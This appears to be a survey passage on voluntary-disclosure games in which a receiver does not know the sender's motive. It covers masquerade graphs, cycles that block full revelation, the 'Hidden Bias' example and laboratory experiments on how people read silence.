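As the doubt q shrinks, the appraiser's loss falls faster than the frequency of silence, and for small q it is roughly q/3. With a 1% doubt, sellers account for about 91% of silences, but the appraiser overestimates their houses by at most 0.09. Taxpayers account for about 91% of the expected squared error because the errors on their houses, though rare, can be large, such as an estimate of 0.09 for a house worth 1. The frequency of silence is therefore a poor measure of the average loss.

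The appraiser could not do better by announcing a tougher reading of silence and sticking to it, because the equilibrium value of m is already the fixed response to silence that minimizes the expected squared error. If the appraiser always read silence as 0, every seller would disclose, and the frequency of silence would fall to 1%. But every taxpayer's house would then be valued at 0, and the expected squared error would rise from 0.0028 to 0.0033.

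These figures assume that both kinds of owner care only about pushing the estimate as far as possible. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (Li and Liu, 2022) studies an expert with a more modest aim, whose ideal action is either b above or b below the receiver's. One example is a salesperson who advises a homeowner on whether to lease or buy solar panels and whose commission may favor either option. Li and Liu leave out large biases and experts who always know the state, but if we assume both, their equilibrium condition becomes the balance derived above.

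An expert who wants the action to be t + b when the state is t gains from silence only if it raises the action by less than 2b. A larger increase would leave the action further from the expert's ideal than disclosing the truth would. This limits how much the two kinds of expert can hide. Suppose that b is 0.1, the expert always knows the state, and the chance q that the bias is negative is 1%. The receiver then estimates the state at about 0.02 after silence, and only about 2% of experts are silent. The expected squared error is about 0.00003, roughly a ninetieth of the error with extreme motives. For small q, the probability of silence is about 2b√q, which still falls slowly as q shrinks but is much lower than with extreme motives.

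### Wolinsky's sender, who can understate but not overstate

The homeowners above can prove the exact value, so a seller can prove a high value and a taxpayer can prove a low one. Wolinsky's sender has evidence in only one direction. *Consulting an Expert with Potentially Conflicting Preferences* (Lanzi and Mathis, 2007) describes the model as one in which the receiver does not know whether the expert wants the receiver's action to be as large or as small as possible. The expert can suppress favorable information but cannot exaggerate it. A homeowner whose only evidence is receipts for improvements is in this position.

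If the receiver knew the motive, a sender who wants a high estimate would reveal everything, and a sender who wants a low one would reveal nothing. Lanzi and Mathis report that Wolinsky found a unique equilibrium outcome that combines these two outcomes. According to Mezzetti, an expert with favorable information above a threshold discloses it fully, and all other types use mixed strategies, choosing among reports at random.

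The five-quality example, with only "at least" evidence, shows how the two outcomes fit together. Let the owner be equally likely to be a seller or a taxpayer. Taxpayers of all five qualities stay silent to hide how good their houses are, and so do sellers of quality 1 and 2. These seven types are equally likely and their qualities add up to 18, so the appraiser responds to silence with an estimate of 18/7, or about 2.6. A seller of quality 3 does better by proving "at least 3". The appraiser reads this report as exactly 3, because no taxpayer would send a report that raises the estimate and a better seller would prove more.

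The random choice arises because "at least 2" must lead to the same estimate as silence. If it led to a higher one, a seller of quality 2 would send it instead of staying silent. If it led to a lower one, taxpayers with quality 2 or more would all switch to it. The silent types can therefore split between the two reports only in proportions that keep both estimates at 18/7.

The model predicts that the receiver can believe a high report, because only a sender who wants a high action would make it. A low report is ambiguous, because the sender may have little to report or may be hiding a great deal.

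We can put the same evidence into the model with values between 0 and 1. Taxpayers now pool at every value, so their average is 0.5, and the balance becomes

pm × m/2 = q(0.5 − m).

Its solution is m = √q/(1 + √q), and an owner pools in this way with probability √q. With equal odds, that probability is 0.71, compared with 0.50 when owners can prove the exact value. With a 1% chance of a taxpayer, it is 0.10 in both cases, because almost all taxpayers were silent anyway.

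With one-sided evidence, which motive is rare also matters. If 99% of owners are taxpayers and 1% are sellers, the probability of pooling is 0.995, and the appraiser learns almost nothing. If owners could prove exact values, they would be silent only a tenth of the time, the same as when 99% of them were sellers. Being nearly sure of the motive therefore helps the receiver much only if the likely sender can prove facts in their own favor.

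### Managers with unknown objectives

Models of corporate disclosure usually assume that a manager wants the highest possible share price. Einhorn dropped the assumption that investors know the manager's reporting objective. *Biased Voluntary Disclosure* (Einhorn and Ziv, 2010) lists uncertainty about this objective as one explanation for why firms withhold information, along with the cost of disclosure and investors' doubts about whether the manager has any information.

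A manager might not want a high price for ordinary reasons. Managers gain from a low price when they are about to buy shares and from a high one when they are about to sell. Mezzetti points to a biotechnology firm that wants to publish its early research to attract funding but also keep it from competitors. Some managers want neither a high nor a low price. *A Model of Voluntary Managerial Disclosure* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2018) cites Warren Buffett's 1988 letter to Berkshire Hathaway's shareholders, in which he said that overvaluation bothered him as much as undervaluation.

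If we treat the homeowners in the table as managers, we can see roughly how large the effect is. Suppose investors think that one manager in ten wants a low price and the rest want a high one. Investors then price silent firms at 0.25. Managers who want a high price stay silent if their firm is worth less than that, and managers who want a low price stay silent if it is worth more. A quarter of silent firms have managers who want a low price, and those firms are worth 0.625 on average. An investor who treated every silent firm as worthless would miss some of the best firms in the market.

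### Unknown motives and uninformed senders

Dye's possibly uninformed sender, whose motive is known, resembles Wolinsky's sender. A taxpayer who can prove nothing useful gives the same report whatever the house is worth, just as an uninformed sender is silent whatever the state is. If a share q of senders are uninformed and the rest want a high estimate, the receiver's estimate after silence is again √q/(1 + √q), and the probability of silence is again √q. In the five-quality example, the estimate is about 2.6, the same as when half of all senders have no evidence.

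So the slow decline is not unique to unknown motives. A 1% chance that the sender is uninformed also leads to silence a tenth of the time. In both models, a few senders would be silent anyway, and many others can stay silent because the receiver cannot tell the two groups apart.

In Dye's model, silence is always bad news, so a receiver who later finds out that a silent sender was informed knows to lower the estimate. When the motive is unknown and the sender can prove the exact state, sellers withhold facts that would lower the estimate and taxpayers withhold facts that would raise it. Silence is therefore bad news if sellers are more common, good news if taxpayers are more common, and no news if the two are equally likely. The receiver already knows that the sender is informed, and needs to find out the motive instead.

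Hummel and colleagues show that, for a wide range of sender preferences, full revelation is never an equilibrium when the sender may be uninformed. Uninformed senders have to stay silent, so the receiver must respond to silence in a way that is right on average, and cannot choose the response that would best deter informed senders from withholding. When the sender is a manager informing investors about a firm's value, what stays hidden depends on how the manager's ideal price varies with that value. If it varies much less than the investors' ideal price does, the manager discloses moderate news and withholds extreme news. In the special case where the manager wants the highest price regardless of value, only bad news is withheld. If the two ideal prices vary about equally, the manager discloses extreme news and withholds moderate news. Hummel and colleagues think this second pattern fits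 the evidence better, since firms are more likely to disclose very bad news than moderately bad news, but they add that none of the studies they cite was a formal test.

Li and Liu combine the two kinds of uncertainty and find that revealing the motive can leave the receiver worse off. Suppose that half of experts are uninformed and the rest are equally likely to want an action 0.2 above or 0.2 below the receiver's ideal. If the receiver does not know the direction of the bias, silence leads to an action of 0.5. Experts with a positive bias withhold states from 0.1 to 0.5, and those with a negative bias withhold states from 0.5 to 0.9. If the receiver learns that the bias is positive, silence leads to an action of 0.42, and the expert withholds states from 0.02 to 0.42.

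The informed expert hides a range of states just as wide as before, so the receiver gains nothing when the expert is informed. But when the expert is uninformed, the best action is 0.5, and the receiver's suspicion now moves the action away from it. The expected squared error rises by about 6%, from 0.0523 to 0.0555. The result is the same if the bias turns out to be negative. Li and Liu find that revealing the motive does harm when the bias is small and the expert is unlikely to be informed. If the expert is always informed, revealing the motive restores full disclosure.

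### When the sender does not know the audience

In *Silence is Safest*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Philip Bond and Yao Zeng study the reverse problem, in which the sender does not know what the receiver wants. For example, a politician deciding whether to publish old tax returns may not know whether voters would rather see a high income, as a sign of success, or a low one, as an excuse for having paid little tax. Suijs (2001) had earlier studied firms that are unsure how investors will respond, in *Voluntary disclosure and risk sharing*. Bond and Zeng argue that this uncertainty alone does not stop unraveling, because senders can still be ranked by the payoff they expect from disclosing. The sender must also dislike risk. Extreme facts would please one audience and put off the other, so senders with such facts stay silent and those with moderate facts disclose. Audiences correctly take silence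 to mean that the facts are extreme in one direction or the other and respond to the average. Bond and Zeng cite a study in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely.

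## A general test for when silence can be read (2014)

The appraiser who faced both sellers and taxpayers could not deter silence, because any interpretation of it would benefit one group or the other. Hagenbach and colleagues showed that this problem can be detected in any disclosure game by checking, for every pair of types, whether the first would gain by being mistaken for the second. Their theorems cover games in which several players show each other evidence before they act, but the method can be explained with one sender and one receiver.

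### Who would pass for whom

Let v(s|t) be the payoff of a sender of type t when the receiver acts as though the type were s. Type t wants to pass for type s if

v(s|t) > v(t|t).

Hagenbach and colleagues define the masquerade relation as a graph with a dot for each type and an arrow from t to s whenever this holds. The graph doesn't depend on how likely each type is, so a 1% doubt about the homeowner's motive rules out full revelation just as a 50% doubt does.

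In the five-quality example, the seller's graph has ten arrows, running from each quality to every higher one. The property owner's graph has the same ten arrows reversed. The doctor's graph has only two arrows, from severity 2 to severity 1 and from severity 4 to severity 5. A doctor whose patient has severity 2 wants surgery of extent 1.2, which is closer to 1 than to 2, but a doctor whose patient has severity 1 gains nothing if the patient is believed to have a different severity.

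On the graph, a worst-case type for a set is a dot with no arrow coming in from the rest of the set. The seller's only worst-case type is quality 1, while the doctor's are severities 2, 3 and 4. The patient could therefore deter silence by reading it as any of these three, not only as severity 3.

The graph also shows how much each type has to prove. In an evidence base, each type has its own message, which proves that the sender's type belongs to a set for which that type is a worst-case type. If every type can prove exactly what it is, those proofs form an evidence base. If no type wants to pass for any other, the types need only send different messages.

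Vague messages can be enough in less simple cases. Suppose a seller has quality 1, 2 or 3 and wants an estimate 0.8 above the truth. A quality-1 seller wants to pass for 2, and a quality-2 seller wants to pass for 3. But a quality-1 seller does not want to pass for 3, because the estimate they want is 1.8, which is closer to 1 than to 3. A quality-3 seller can then send "1 or 3", a quality-2 seller "2 or 3", and a quality-1 seller "1 or 2". Each message is true of two qualities, but the buyer learns the exact one because a seller with the other quality would not want to send it. If a quality-3 seller could send only "2 or 3" or nothing, there would be no evidence base, because a quality-2 seller could do the same in either case.

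Theorem 1 of Hagenbach and colleagues concerns fully revealing equilibria in which the receiver attributes any unexpected message to one type with certainty. Such an equilibrium exists if and only if the sender has an evidence base and every set that a message can prove has a worst-case type. Mathis had already observed, for a class of games with one sender and one receiver, that full revelation requires an evidence base. The restriction to a single type matters because Seidmann and Winter's receiver could also deter a vague message by compromising between several states, and the Hidden Bias example below depends on such a response.

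When there are several listeners, they must also all attribute an unexpected message to the same type, whatever each of them knows privately. Sequential equilibrium, the equilibrium concept that Hagenbach and colleagues use, requires this.

### Graphs without cycles

A cycle is a chain of arrows that returns to its starting point, as when two types each want to pass for the other. Hagenbach and colleagues show that every finite set of types has a worst-case type if and only if the graph has no cycles, so there is no need to check every provable set.

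If some types form a cycle, each has an arrow coming in from another, so the set of those types has no worst-case type. Conversely, suppose that a finite set has no worst-case type. Then for every member, some other member wants to pass for it. Because the set is finite, following these arrows backward from any member must eventually lead to a type already visited, which completes a cycle.

When there are no cycles, we can also give each type a score so that every arrow leads from a lower score to a higher one. A skeptical receiver attributes each message to the lowest-scoring type that could send it. If all types have the same preferences, as in the original seller example, the payoff from passing for a type can serve as its score, so a cycle is impossible.

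Without cycles, a fully revealing equilibrium exists if and only if there is an evidence base, and giving the sender more messages can never destroy it. Extra messages can destroy it when there are cycles. Suppose that quality 1 wants to pass only for 2, 2 only for 3, and 3 only for 1. Any two of them have a worst-case type, so a receiver can interpret "1 or 2", "2 or 3" and "1 or 3". If silence is also possible, it covers all three, and none of them is a worst-case type. A later laboratory experiment examined whether such cycles matter to real people.

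A cycle does no harm if every message available to the types in it is also available to a type that nobody wants to pass for. This is why the receiver could deter silence when the sender's ideal was 0.15 − 0.5t and the only alternative to silence was exact proof. The types in states 0 and 0.2 want to pass for each other, but nobody wants to pass for the type in state 1, which can also stay silent.

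The test establishes whether full revelation is possible but does not predict that it will happen. Ali and colleagues assume that every message has a worst-case type and apply their results to insurance. In 2008 the US Congress barred health insurers from basing contracts on genetic tests, partly because it was concerned that people who were free to show their results would end up having to show them. In the model, applicants might reveal everything or very little, so the effect of allowing disclosure depends on which equilibrium follows.

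*Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) proposes narrowing down the equilibria by rejecting any in which a group of types could announce a joint change of messages that would benefit every member, given that the receiver correctly works out who has joined. The paper assumes that all types have the same preferences, so it does not cover senders with different hidden motives.

### Four conditions that rule out cycles

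Hagenbach and colleagues list four conditions, each sufficient on its own. Each requires that the types can be ranked, though not necessarily in their natural order. For the property owner, for instance, the "highest" type is the lowest quality.

| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | No type ever loses by passing for a higher type instead of a lower one | The seller who wants the highest estimate |
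| Increasing differences | The gain from passing for a higher type instead of a lower one never falls as the true type rises | The manager whose ideal price is 0.375 + 0.25t, with squared losses |
| Single-crossing differences | If one type prefers passing for the higher of two types, so does every type above it | The same manager, if mistakes matter more to them in some states than in others |
| Single peak with no mutual imitation | Each type's payoff has a single peak as the type it passes for rises, and no two types each gain by passing for the other | The seller who wants an estimate 0.8 above the truth |

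Most earlier work relied on monotonicity. Giovannoni and Seidmann used the last condition in 2007, and Seidmann and Winter's 1997 existence result follows from it when the receiver's ideal action rises strictly with the state. Hagenbach and colleagues believe they were the first to show that either of the two middle conditions is enough. Increasing differences implies single-crossing differences, and neither requires a single peak.

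The proof for single-crossing differences works by shortening cycles. Suppose there is a cycle of three or more types, and let L be the lowest. L wants to pass for some higher type H, and some other type P wants to pass for L. L prefers being taken for H to being taken for L, so P, which is higher than L, must too. P already prefers being taken for L to the truth, so P also wants to pass for H. We can therefore remove L and still have a cycle. Repeating this leaves two types that want to pass for each other. That is impossible, because if the lower type prefers being taken for the higher one, the higher type must too, so it doesn't want to pass for the lower one.

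A different shortcut works when payoffs have a single peak. In any cycle of three or more types, at least one arrow skips over another member of the cycle. The type at the start of that arrow must also gain by passing for the member in between, which gives a shorter cycle. As before, repeating this step would leave only a pair, and the condition rules out such pairs.

These conditions explain the pattern in the examples with a known motive. Suppose that the receiver wants t, the sender wants i(t), and the sender's loss is the squared distance from that ideal. The gain from passing for a higher state s′ instead of a lower state s is then

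(s′ − s)(2i(t) − s′ − s).

This rises with t whenever i(t) does. The graphs for the doctor and the manager therefore have no cycles, even though one is biased outward and the other inward. The graph for the sender who wants 1 − t has a cycle.

Hagenbach and colleagues extend this to types with several dimensions. For example, a sender might want to exaggerate one feature and play down another. If the receiver's ideal action matches the type in both dimensions, there are no cycles as long as the sender does not want to play down the second feature so much that its sign changes.

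### Knowing which side a speaker is on

In a jury, the right reading of silence can vary from one speaker to the next. Suppose jurors hold separate pieces of evidence and discuss them before voting on whether to convict. All of them are more willing to convict when the evidence of guilt is stronger, but some require stronger evidence than others, and everyone knows which jurors these are. The decisive juror is the one whose vote would settle the verdict if all the evidence were known.

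Jurors who are harder to convince than the decisive juror never gain by making the evidence of guilt look stronger, so the others can read their silence as hiding the strongest possible evidence of guilt. Jurors who are easier to convince have the opposite aim, so the others can read their silence as hiding the strongest evidence of innocence. Hagenbach and colleagues show that full revelation is then possible under any voting rule if the jurors can provide the right evidence. When voters differ in more complicated ways, the result generally requires their evidence to be statistically independent. In the online appendix, they drop this requirement by using a weaker equilibrium concept, which lets the others interpret one person's silence in light of what everyone else has revealed.

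This approach depends on knowing which side each juror is on, but not on knowing how strongly they feel. Another of their examples makes the distinction clearer. An expert wants the receiver to act on the truth, but also earns a reward for appearing close to the position of a lobby. Put the possible findings on a line from 0 to 1. If the expert's finding is t and the receiver takes it to be s, the payoff is

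−|s − t| − λ × (distance from s to the nearest lobby),

where λ is positive and measures how much the reward matters.

No expert wants the receiver to think their finding is further from the lobbies than it is, since this would reduce the reward and move the receiver away from the truth. The receiver can therefore read silence as the finding furthest from any lobby. If there is one lobby at 1, that finding is 0. If there are lobbies at both 0 and 1 and the expert earns the reward from whichever is nearer, it is 0.5. In either case, the receiver does not need to know λ.

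Suppose the expert works for only one of the two lobbies and the receiver does not know which. If λ is 2, an expert with a finding of 0.3 who works for the lobby at 1 gets −1.4 if the receiver learns the truth and −1 if the receiver believes the finding is 0.7. An expert with a finding of 0.7 who works for the lobby at 0 likewise gets −1.4 if the receiver learns the truth and −1 if the receiver believes the finding is 0.3. Each wants to be mistaken for the other, so the graph has a cycle.

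### The Hidden Bias example

Hagenbach and colleagues study a cycle of this kind in an example they call "Hidden Bias". A receiver can adopt policy A, adopt policy B or keep the status quo. The sender has evidence that favors one of the policies and privately prefers one of them, so there are four types, all equally likely. In each type's name, the small letter is the policy the sender prefers and the capital letter is the policy the evidence favors. Each cell of the table gives the sender's payoff first and the receiver's second.

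| Type | Sender prefers | Evidence favors | Policy A | Policy B | Status quo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aA | A | A | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | x, y |
| aB | A | B | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | x, y |
| bA | B | A | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | x, y |
| bB | B | B | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | x, y |

The payoffs from the status quo, x and y, are both below 1, so a receiver who knows which policy the evidence favors always adopts that policy. The sender can prove which policy the evidence favors or stay silent. The sender can also make claims about their own preference but cannot prove them.

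Types aA and bB get the policy they want when the truth is known, so they have no reason to pass for another type. Type aB wants policy A, but the truth would lead to B, so it wants to pass for aA or bA, the types with evidence for A. Likewise, type bA wants to pass for aB or bB, the types with evidence for B. Each of the four types is therefore one that some other type wants to pass for. Since every type can stay silent, silence has no worst-case type.

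The evidence base exists here, and the only problem is that the receiver cannot interpret silence. A sender who proves that the evidence favors A must be aA or bA, and neither wants to pass for the other, because the receiver adopts A in both cases. The two can even reveal their preferences truthfully by sending different versions of the same proof.

### The status quo as a punishment

If the receiver attributes silence to a single type, they adopt A or B, and either aB or bA gets the policy it wants by saying nothing. Choosing at random between the policies is no better, since both types then have some chance of getting the policy they want. To deter both from staying silent, the receiver must respond to silence by keeping the status quo.

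Two conditions make this possible. First, the receiver must be willing to keep the status quo after silence. Let p be the probability the receiver then assigns to the evidence favoring A. Policy A has an expected payoff of 2p − 1, and policy B has 1 − 2p. The better of the two is worth at least 0, and exactly 0 when p is one half. Some belief therefore justifies the status quo if and only if its payoff to the receiver, y, is at least 0, so that the receiver likes the status quo at least as much as a random choice between the policies.

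The sender must also dislike the status quo enough. Types aB and bA get −1 if they reveal the truth, so they will stay silent if silence gives them more. Hagenbach and colleagues state the condition as x below −1, meaning that every sender likes the status quo less than their least favored policy. At exactly −1, aB and bA are indifferent, and full revelation is still an equilibrium.

Suppose x is −2 and y is 0.2. The receiver keeps the status quo after silence if they put the probability that the evidence favors A between 0.4 and 0.6. A silent sender then gets −2, so even aB and bA prefer to prove the facts that count against them. The receiver deters silence by remaining undecided about what it hides. If they became certain of any one type, they would adopt a policy, and senders would no longer face the threat of the status quo.

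The appraiser had no option that was bad for both kinds of sender, as the status quo is in this example, because every estimate that was bad for sellers was good for taxpayers. A receiver also cannot create this punishment just by announcing that it will keep the status quo if the sender is silent. If y is −0.2, a receiver who has heard nothing would rather pick a policy at random than keep the status quo, and the sender knows this.

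### What the receiver can still learn

If y is negative or x is above −1, full revelation is impossible. In the receiver's best equilibrium, aA and bB disclose their evidence, and aB and bA stay silent. The receiver concludes that silence is equally likely to come from aB or bA. The receiver then keeps the status quo if y is at least 0, and otherwise picks either policy or chooses between them at random.

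The receiver therefore learns what the evidence favors from half of all types. When y is negative, the choice after silence is right half the time, so the receiver chooses correctly in three quarters of all cases. The expected payoff is 0.5, compared with 1 under full revelation and 0 with no information. In the homeowner example with equal odds, half of all owners were likewise silent, and half of the benefit of full information was lost.

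We can also see what happens if one preference is more common than the other. Let q be the probability that the sender prefers B, with q no higher than one half, and suppose that this preference is unrelated to the evidence and that y is negative. If the receiver adopts A after silence with probability z, type aB can get A at least that often, and type bA can get B with a probability of at least 1 − z. The probability of a wrong choice is therefore at least

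z(1 − q)/2 + (1 − z)q/2.

The chance of a wrong choice is lowest when z is 0, where it equals q/2. The receiver can achieve this minimum in equilibrium by reading silence as evidence for B, which deters the more common kind of sender. With a 1% chance that the sender prefers B, full revelation fails, but the receiver makes the wrong choice in only 0.5% of cases.

### Proving the facts and proving the motive

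When only the state is private, there is often an arrow from a low state to a high one but no arrow back. When the motive is private too, a type is a state plus a motive, and arrows in both directions arise easily. A sender with low evidence who wants a high action would like to pass for one with high evidence who wants a low action, and vice versa, so both can stay silent.

How large a bias must be to prevent full revelation depends on how far apart the states are. Suppose that quality is a whole number from 1 to 5 and the sender wants an estimate either 0.4 above or 0.4 below the truth. Passing for a neighboring quality would move the estimate further from what the sender wants, so the graph has no arrows and full revelation is possible even though the receiver doesn't know the direction of the bias. If the bias is 0.6 either way, a sender of quality 2 who wants 2.6 and a sender of quality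 3 who wants 2.4 would each gain by passing for the other. This forms a cycle, and no estimate the receiver could make after silence would deter every type from staying silent. When the state can take any value in a range, there is always a nearby state to imitate, so even a small bias of unknown direction can produce a cycle.

Gao (2024), in *Essays on Communication and Signaling*, proves a general result for evidence of this continuous kind. The sender has a private motive, observes one signal, and can either show or withhold it. Gao assumes that the lowest action any sender might want is below every action the receiver would take on seeing a signal, and that the highest is above all of them. Silence again has no worst-case type. In every equilibrium, it leads to an action somewhere in the middle, and senders withhold some high signals and some low ones. Every kind of sender, with at most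 one exception, withholds something.

Better proof of the state does not solve this problem. In the Hidden Bias example, aB can already prove that the evidence favors B, but doing so leads to the policy aB does not want. More precise evidence would not change what aB wants, and aB could still say nothing. Likewise, a perfect survey helps only a homeowner who wants to show it.

Proof of the sender's motive can help, but it matters whether the sender can choose to withhold it. Suppose senders in the Hidden Bias example can also prove which policy they prefer. A receiver who sees only proof that the sender prefers A can infer that the evidence favors B, because a sender who preferred A and had evidence for it would have shown that evidence. Type aB therefore gains nothing by proving only their preference. All four types can still stay completely silent, so the cycle remains, and the option of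 proving the motive does not restore full revelation. Li and Liu likewise find that an expert whose bias may go either way would not disclose it voluntarily.

If every sender must prove their motive, no message is available to both aB and bA. The receiver can then infer from silence about the evidence that it favors B when the sender prefers A, and that it favors A when the sender prefers B. Each silence has a worst-case type, so full revelation is an equilibrium.

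The receiver may need to learn only the direction of the sender's motive. In an example from Gao, a voter follows a journalist who has information about how much the government should spend and a private stake in higher or lower spending. If the voter and the journalist respond equally strongly to the facts, the journalist discloses everything once the voter knows the direction of that stake, even if its size remains unknown.

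If the voter responds more than twice as strongly as the journalist, full disclosure is not guaranteed even when the voter knows the exact stake. Like the manager who prefers a steady share price, the journalist may withhold big news for fear that the voter will overreact. A fully revealing equilibrium still exists, because the journalist's ideal rises with the state and so the graph for a known stake has no cycles. But there may be other equilibria in which the journalist stays silent about some of the facts.

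## What people do in disclosure experiments (2018–2026)

A graph of which senders would want to be mistaken for which others shows whether a receiver could deter silence, but not whether a real receiver would. If the receiver doesn't know which way the sender is biased, there may be no reading of silence that deters every sender from staying silent. A skeptical reading does exist when the direction is known, but people may be too trusting to adopt it. Laboratory experiments give some idea of how much information is lost to each problem.

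### A game with two cards

Hagenbach and Perez-Richet (2018), in *Communication with Evidence in the Lab*, tested whether cycles in the graph matter to real players. In each game, a computer dealt the sender two yellow cards, two blue cards or one of each, with equal probability. The sender could show the receiver both cards, one card or neither. The receiver then in effect guessed the pair by choosing one of three actions, and earned 3 points for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one.

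The experiment had 21 sessions and 354 subjects, mostly students at two French engineering schools. Each subject kept the same role and played 20 or 30 rounds of a single game, with a randomly chosen partner each round. This produced 3,690 games. After every round, both players saw the cards, the receiver's choice and the payoffs.

Only the sender's payoffs, also 0 or 3, differed between sessions. They produced 11 graphs, six without cycles and five with them. In one game without a cycle, the sender wanted the receiver to guess more blue cards than there were, much like a seller whose product has three possible qualities. In one game with a cycle, a sender with two cards of the same color earned points if the receiver guessed two of the other color. A sender with one blue and one yellow card wanted the receiver to guess correctly.

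Both players could see all the payoffs, so the receiver knew the sender's motive. The experiment tested the kind of cycle that a hidden motive can create, as in the Hidden Bias example. Hagenbach and Perez-Richet point out that cycles can also arise when everyone knows the motive. For example, a phone company that has decided to start making tablets wants its rival to think it has not, so that the rival does not prepare. If it has decided against tablets, it wants the rival to waste money preparing.

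Hagenbach and Perez-Richet call a type envious if it would gain by passing for another type, and satisfied otherwise. Satisfied senders showed both cards about 95% of the time. Envious senders did so about 5% of the time, whether or not the game had a cycle. When envious senders held something back, they showed no cards 60% of the time and one card 40% of the time.

Receivers almost never made a guess that contradicted the cards they saw. They guessed correctly in 80% of games without cycles and 62% of games with cycles, so they earned about 2.4 and 1.9 points per game, respectively. Without communication, they would have averaged 1 point.

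Satisfied senders earned close to the maximum of 3 points in both kinds of game. Envious senders earned points only when the receiver guessed wrong, so, given the receivers' error rates, these senders earned at most about 1.1 points per game without cycles and 1.5 per game with cycles. Overall, they earned less than they would have if receivers had guessed at random, mainly because of the games without cycles.

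The gap between 80% and 62% overstates the effect of cycles, however. Envious types made up 75% of senders in the games with cycles but 56% in the others, so receivers in games with cycles more often faced a sender with a reason to hide the truth. The table separates the games by the number of envious types and includes only those in which full revelation is possible in theory.

| Type of game | Games played | Correct guesses | Correct guesses after silence | Silences read skeptically |
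|---|---|---|---|---|
| One envious type, no cycle | 580 | 96% | 94% | 98% |
| Two envious types, no cycle | 1,280 | 73% | 50% | 68% |
| Two envious types, each wanting to pass for the other | 650 | 72% | 51% | 8% |

Accuracy fell by 23 percentage points when the number of envious types rose from one to two, and by only one more point when the two were arranged in a cycle. In both kinds of game with two envious types, receivers did only slightly better than they would have by knowing that the satisfied type always discloses and guessing between the other two, which would have made them right two-thirds of the time.

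In the remaining games with cycles, full revelation is impossible even in theory, and receivers were correct about 57% of the time. But all three types were envious in more than 40% of those games, so this figure does not isolate the effect of a cycle either.

### Why elimination fits better than equilibrium

Hagenbach and Perez-Richet explain these results with a procedure that does not require players to be in equilibrium or to calculate probabilities. It uses obvious dominance, which Shengwu Li introduced in 2017. One strategy obviously dominates another if, from the point where the two first differ, its worst possible result is at least as good as the other's best. Players discard obviously dominated strategies, then any that become obviously dominated as a result, and repeat until none are left.

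In the game where the sender wants the receiver to guess more blue cards, the procedure has four steps:

1. The receiver discards any guess that the evidence contradicts. After seeing a yellow card, for instance, the receiver never guesses two blue.
2. A sender with two blue cards shows both, which guarantees 3 points. The other senders hold something back, because showing both cards would guarantee them nothing. A sender with one of each also never shows just the yellow card, since this would rule out the guess of two blue that the sender wants.
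3. The receiver stops attributing silence to a sender with two blue cards. A single yellow card now has to mean two yellow, and a single blue card has to mean one of each.
4. A sender with two yellow cards no longer shows one of them, and stays silent.

The procedure stops there. Silence can still mean two yellow cards or one of each, and the receiver may guess either. In a fully revealing equilibrium, only a sender with two yellow cards could stay silent. But a sender with one of each earns nothing from either guess, so has no reason to avoid being mistaken for a sender with two yellow cards. In the five-quality example, by contrast, a seller of quality 2 strictly gains by being told apart from a seller of quality 1.

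Gullible receivers therefore do not fully explain the low accuracy in games with two envious types. At the end of one session of this game, receivers estimated on average that 60% of silent senders had two yellow cards, and 59% actually did. In another session, their average estimate was 48%, and the true figure was 61%.

The procedure also explains why receivers so rarely read silence skeptically in the game where a sender with two yellow cards and a sender with two blue cards each want to be mistaken for the other. This cycle does not rule out full revelation, because a sender with one card of each color can send any message that both of these types can send. If receivers attributed silence to that sender, they would deter both other types from staying silent. But a sender with one of each can guarantee 3 points by showing both cards. A receiver who realizes this stops attributing silence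 to that sender, and so gives up the only reading that would deter the other two.

Receivers guessed one of each after only 8% of silences. In the two sessions of this game where the experimenters also asked about beliefs, no sender with one of each stayed silent, so the skeptical reading would have been wrong every time. That reading would be correct in a fully revealing equilibrium, where only senders with one of each stay silent, if anyone does.

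About 97% of receivers' decisions and 86% of senders' decisions were consistent with every step of the elimination procedure. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium is harder to test because in many of the games it allows almost any average payoff. Fully revealing equilibrium makes sharper predictions, but it fits well only in games with one envious type, where elimination also leads to full revelation. In the other games without cycles, elimination allows full revelation but does not require it. In the game with the yellow and blue cycle, elimination rules out full revelation.

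The percentages are high partly because many decisions could not have violated the procedure. A receiver who sees no cards, for example, cannot contradict the evidence. When a violation was possible, people followed the short chains of reasoning much more reliably than the long ones. Receivers contradicted the evidence only 1% of the time, and satisfied senders held something back 5% of the time. But 17% of the time receivers attributed a message to an envious sender who could not have gained from it, and 33% of the time senders failed the last step.

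### Too much trust when the direction is known

*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) uses almost exactly the five-quality example, with a secret number from 1 to 5 in place of the quality. The sender can only report the number or say nothing. In the main sessions, 324 subjects each played 45 rounds, for 7,290 games in total.

Senders with a 4 or 5 reported it more than 90% of the time, and senders with a 3 did so more than 80% of the time. Senders with a 2 reported it only 45% of the time, and senders with a 1 only 11%. Unraveling therefore started at the top, as the theory predicts, but stalled at 2. If all five numbers came up equally often, the unreported numbers averaged at most about 1.9.

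Receivers who got no feedback guessed about 2.2 or 2.3 when the sender stayed silent, so a sender with a 2 could gain slightly by saying nothing. These receivers recognized that silence was bad news but underestimated how bad it was. Senders' beliefs about receivers' guesses were correct on average. In sessions with ten possible numbers, receivers guessed 3.4 after silence, while the unreported numbers averaged 2.6.

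When subjects learned the secret number after each round, the average guess after silence fell to 1.9 and senders reported the number 2 more often. Jin and colleagues found much slower improvement when subjects saw only how often senders overall had reported each number. Subjects also took turns as the sender, but as a group they were still too trusting as receivers, even though they withheld information shrewdly as senders.

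*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes a similar asymmetry when senders have two attributes to disclose instead of one. Senders disclosed more bad news because they expected receivers to be suspicious of a sender who revealed only one attribute, but receivers did not become more skeptical.

People can also put too much trust in evidence the sender has selected. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) had 414 subjects play a game with an urn that was equally likely to be red or yellow. Both kinds of urn held balls lettered A to D, but 45% of the balls in the red urn were As, compared with 10% in the yellow one. The sender saw the urn's color, drew some balls from it and chose which to show the receiver. The receiver then stated the probability that the urn was red, which the sender always wanted to be as high as possible.

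In some sessions the sender drew one or three balls and could show them all. Senders showed about two-thirds of them, compared with at least 73% to 78% in the experimenters' benchmark equilibrium. When senders showed nothing, receivers put the probability 10 to 15 percentage points too high, given how senders actually behaved. Receivers' errors were much smaller when they saw all the balls.

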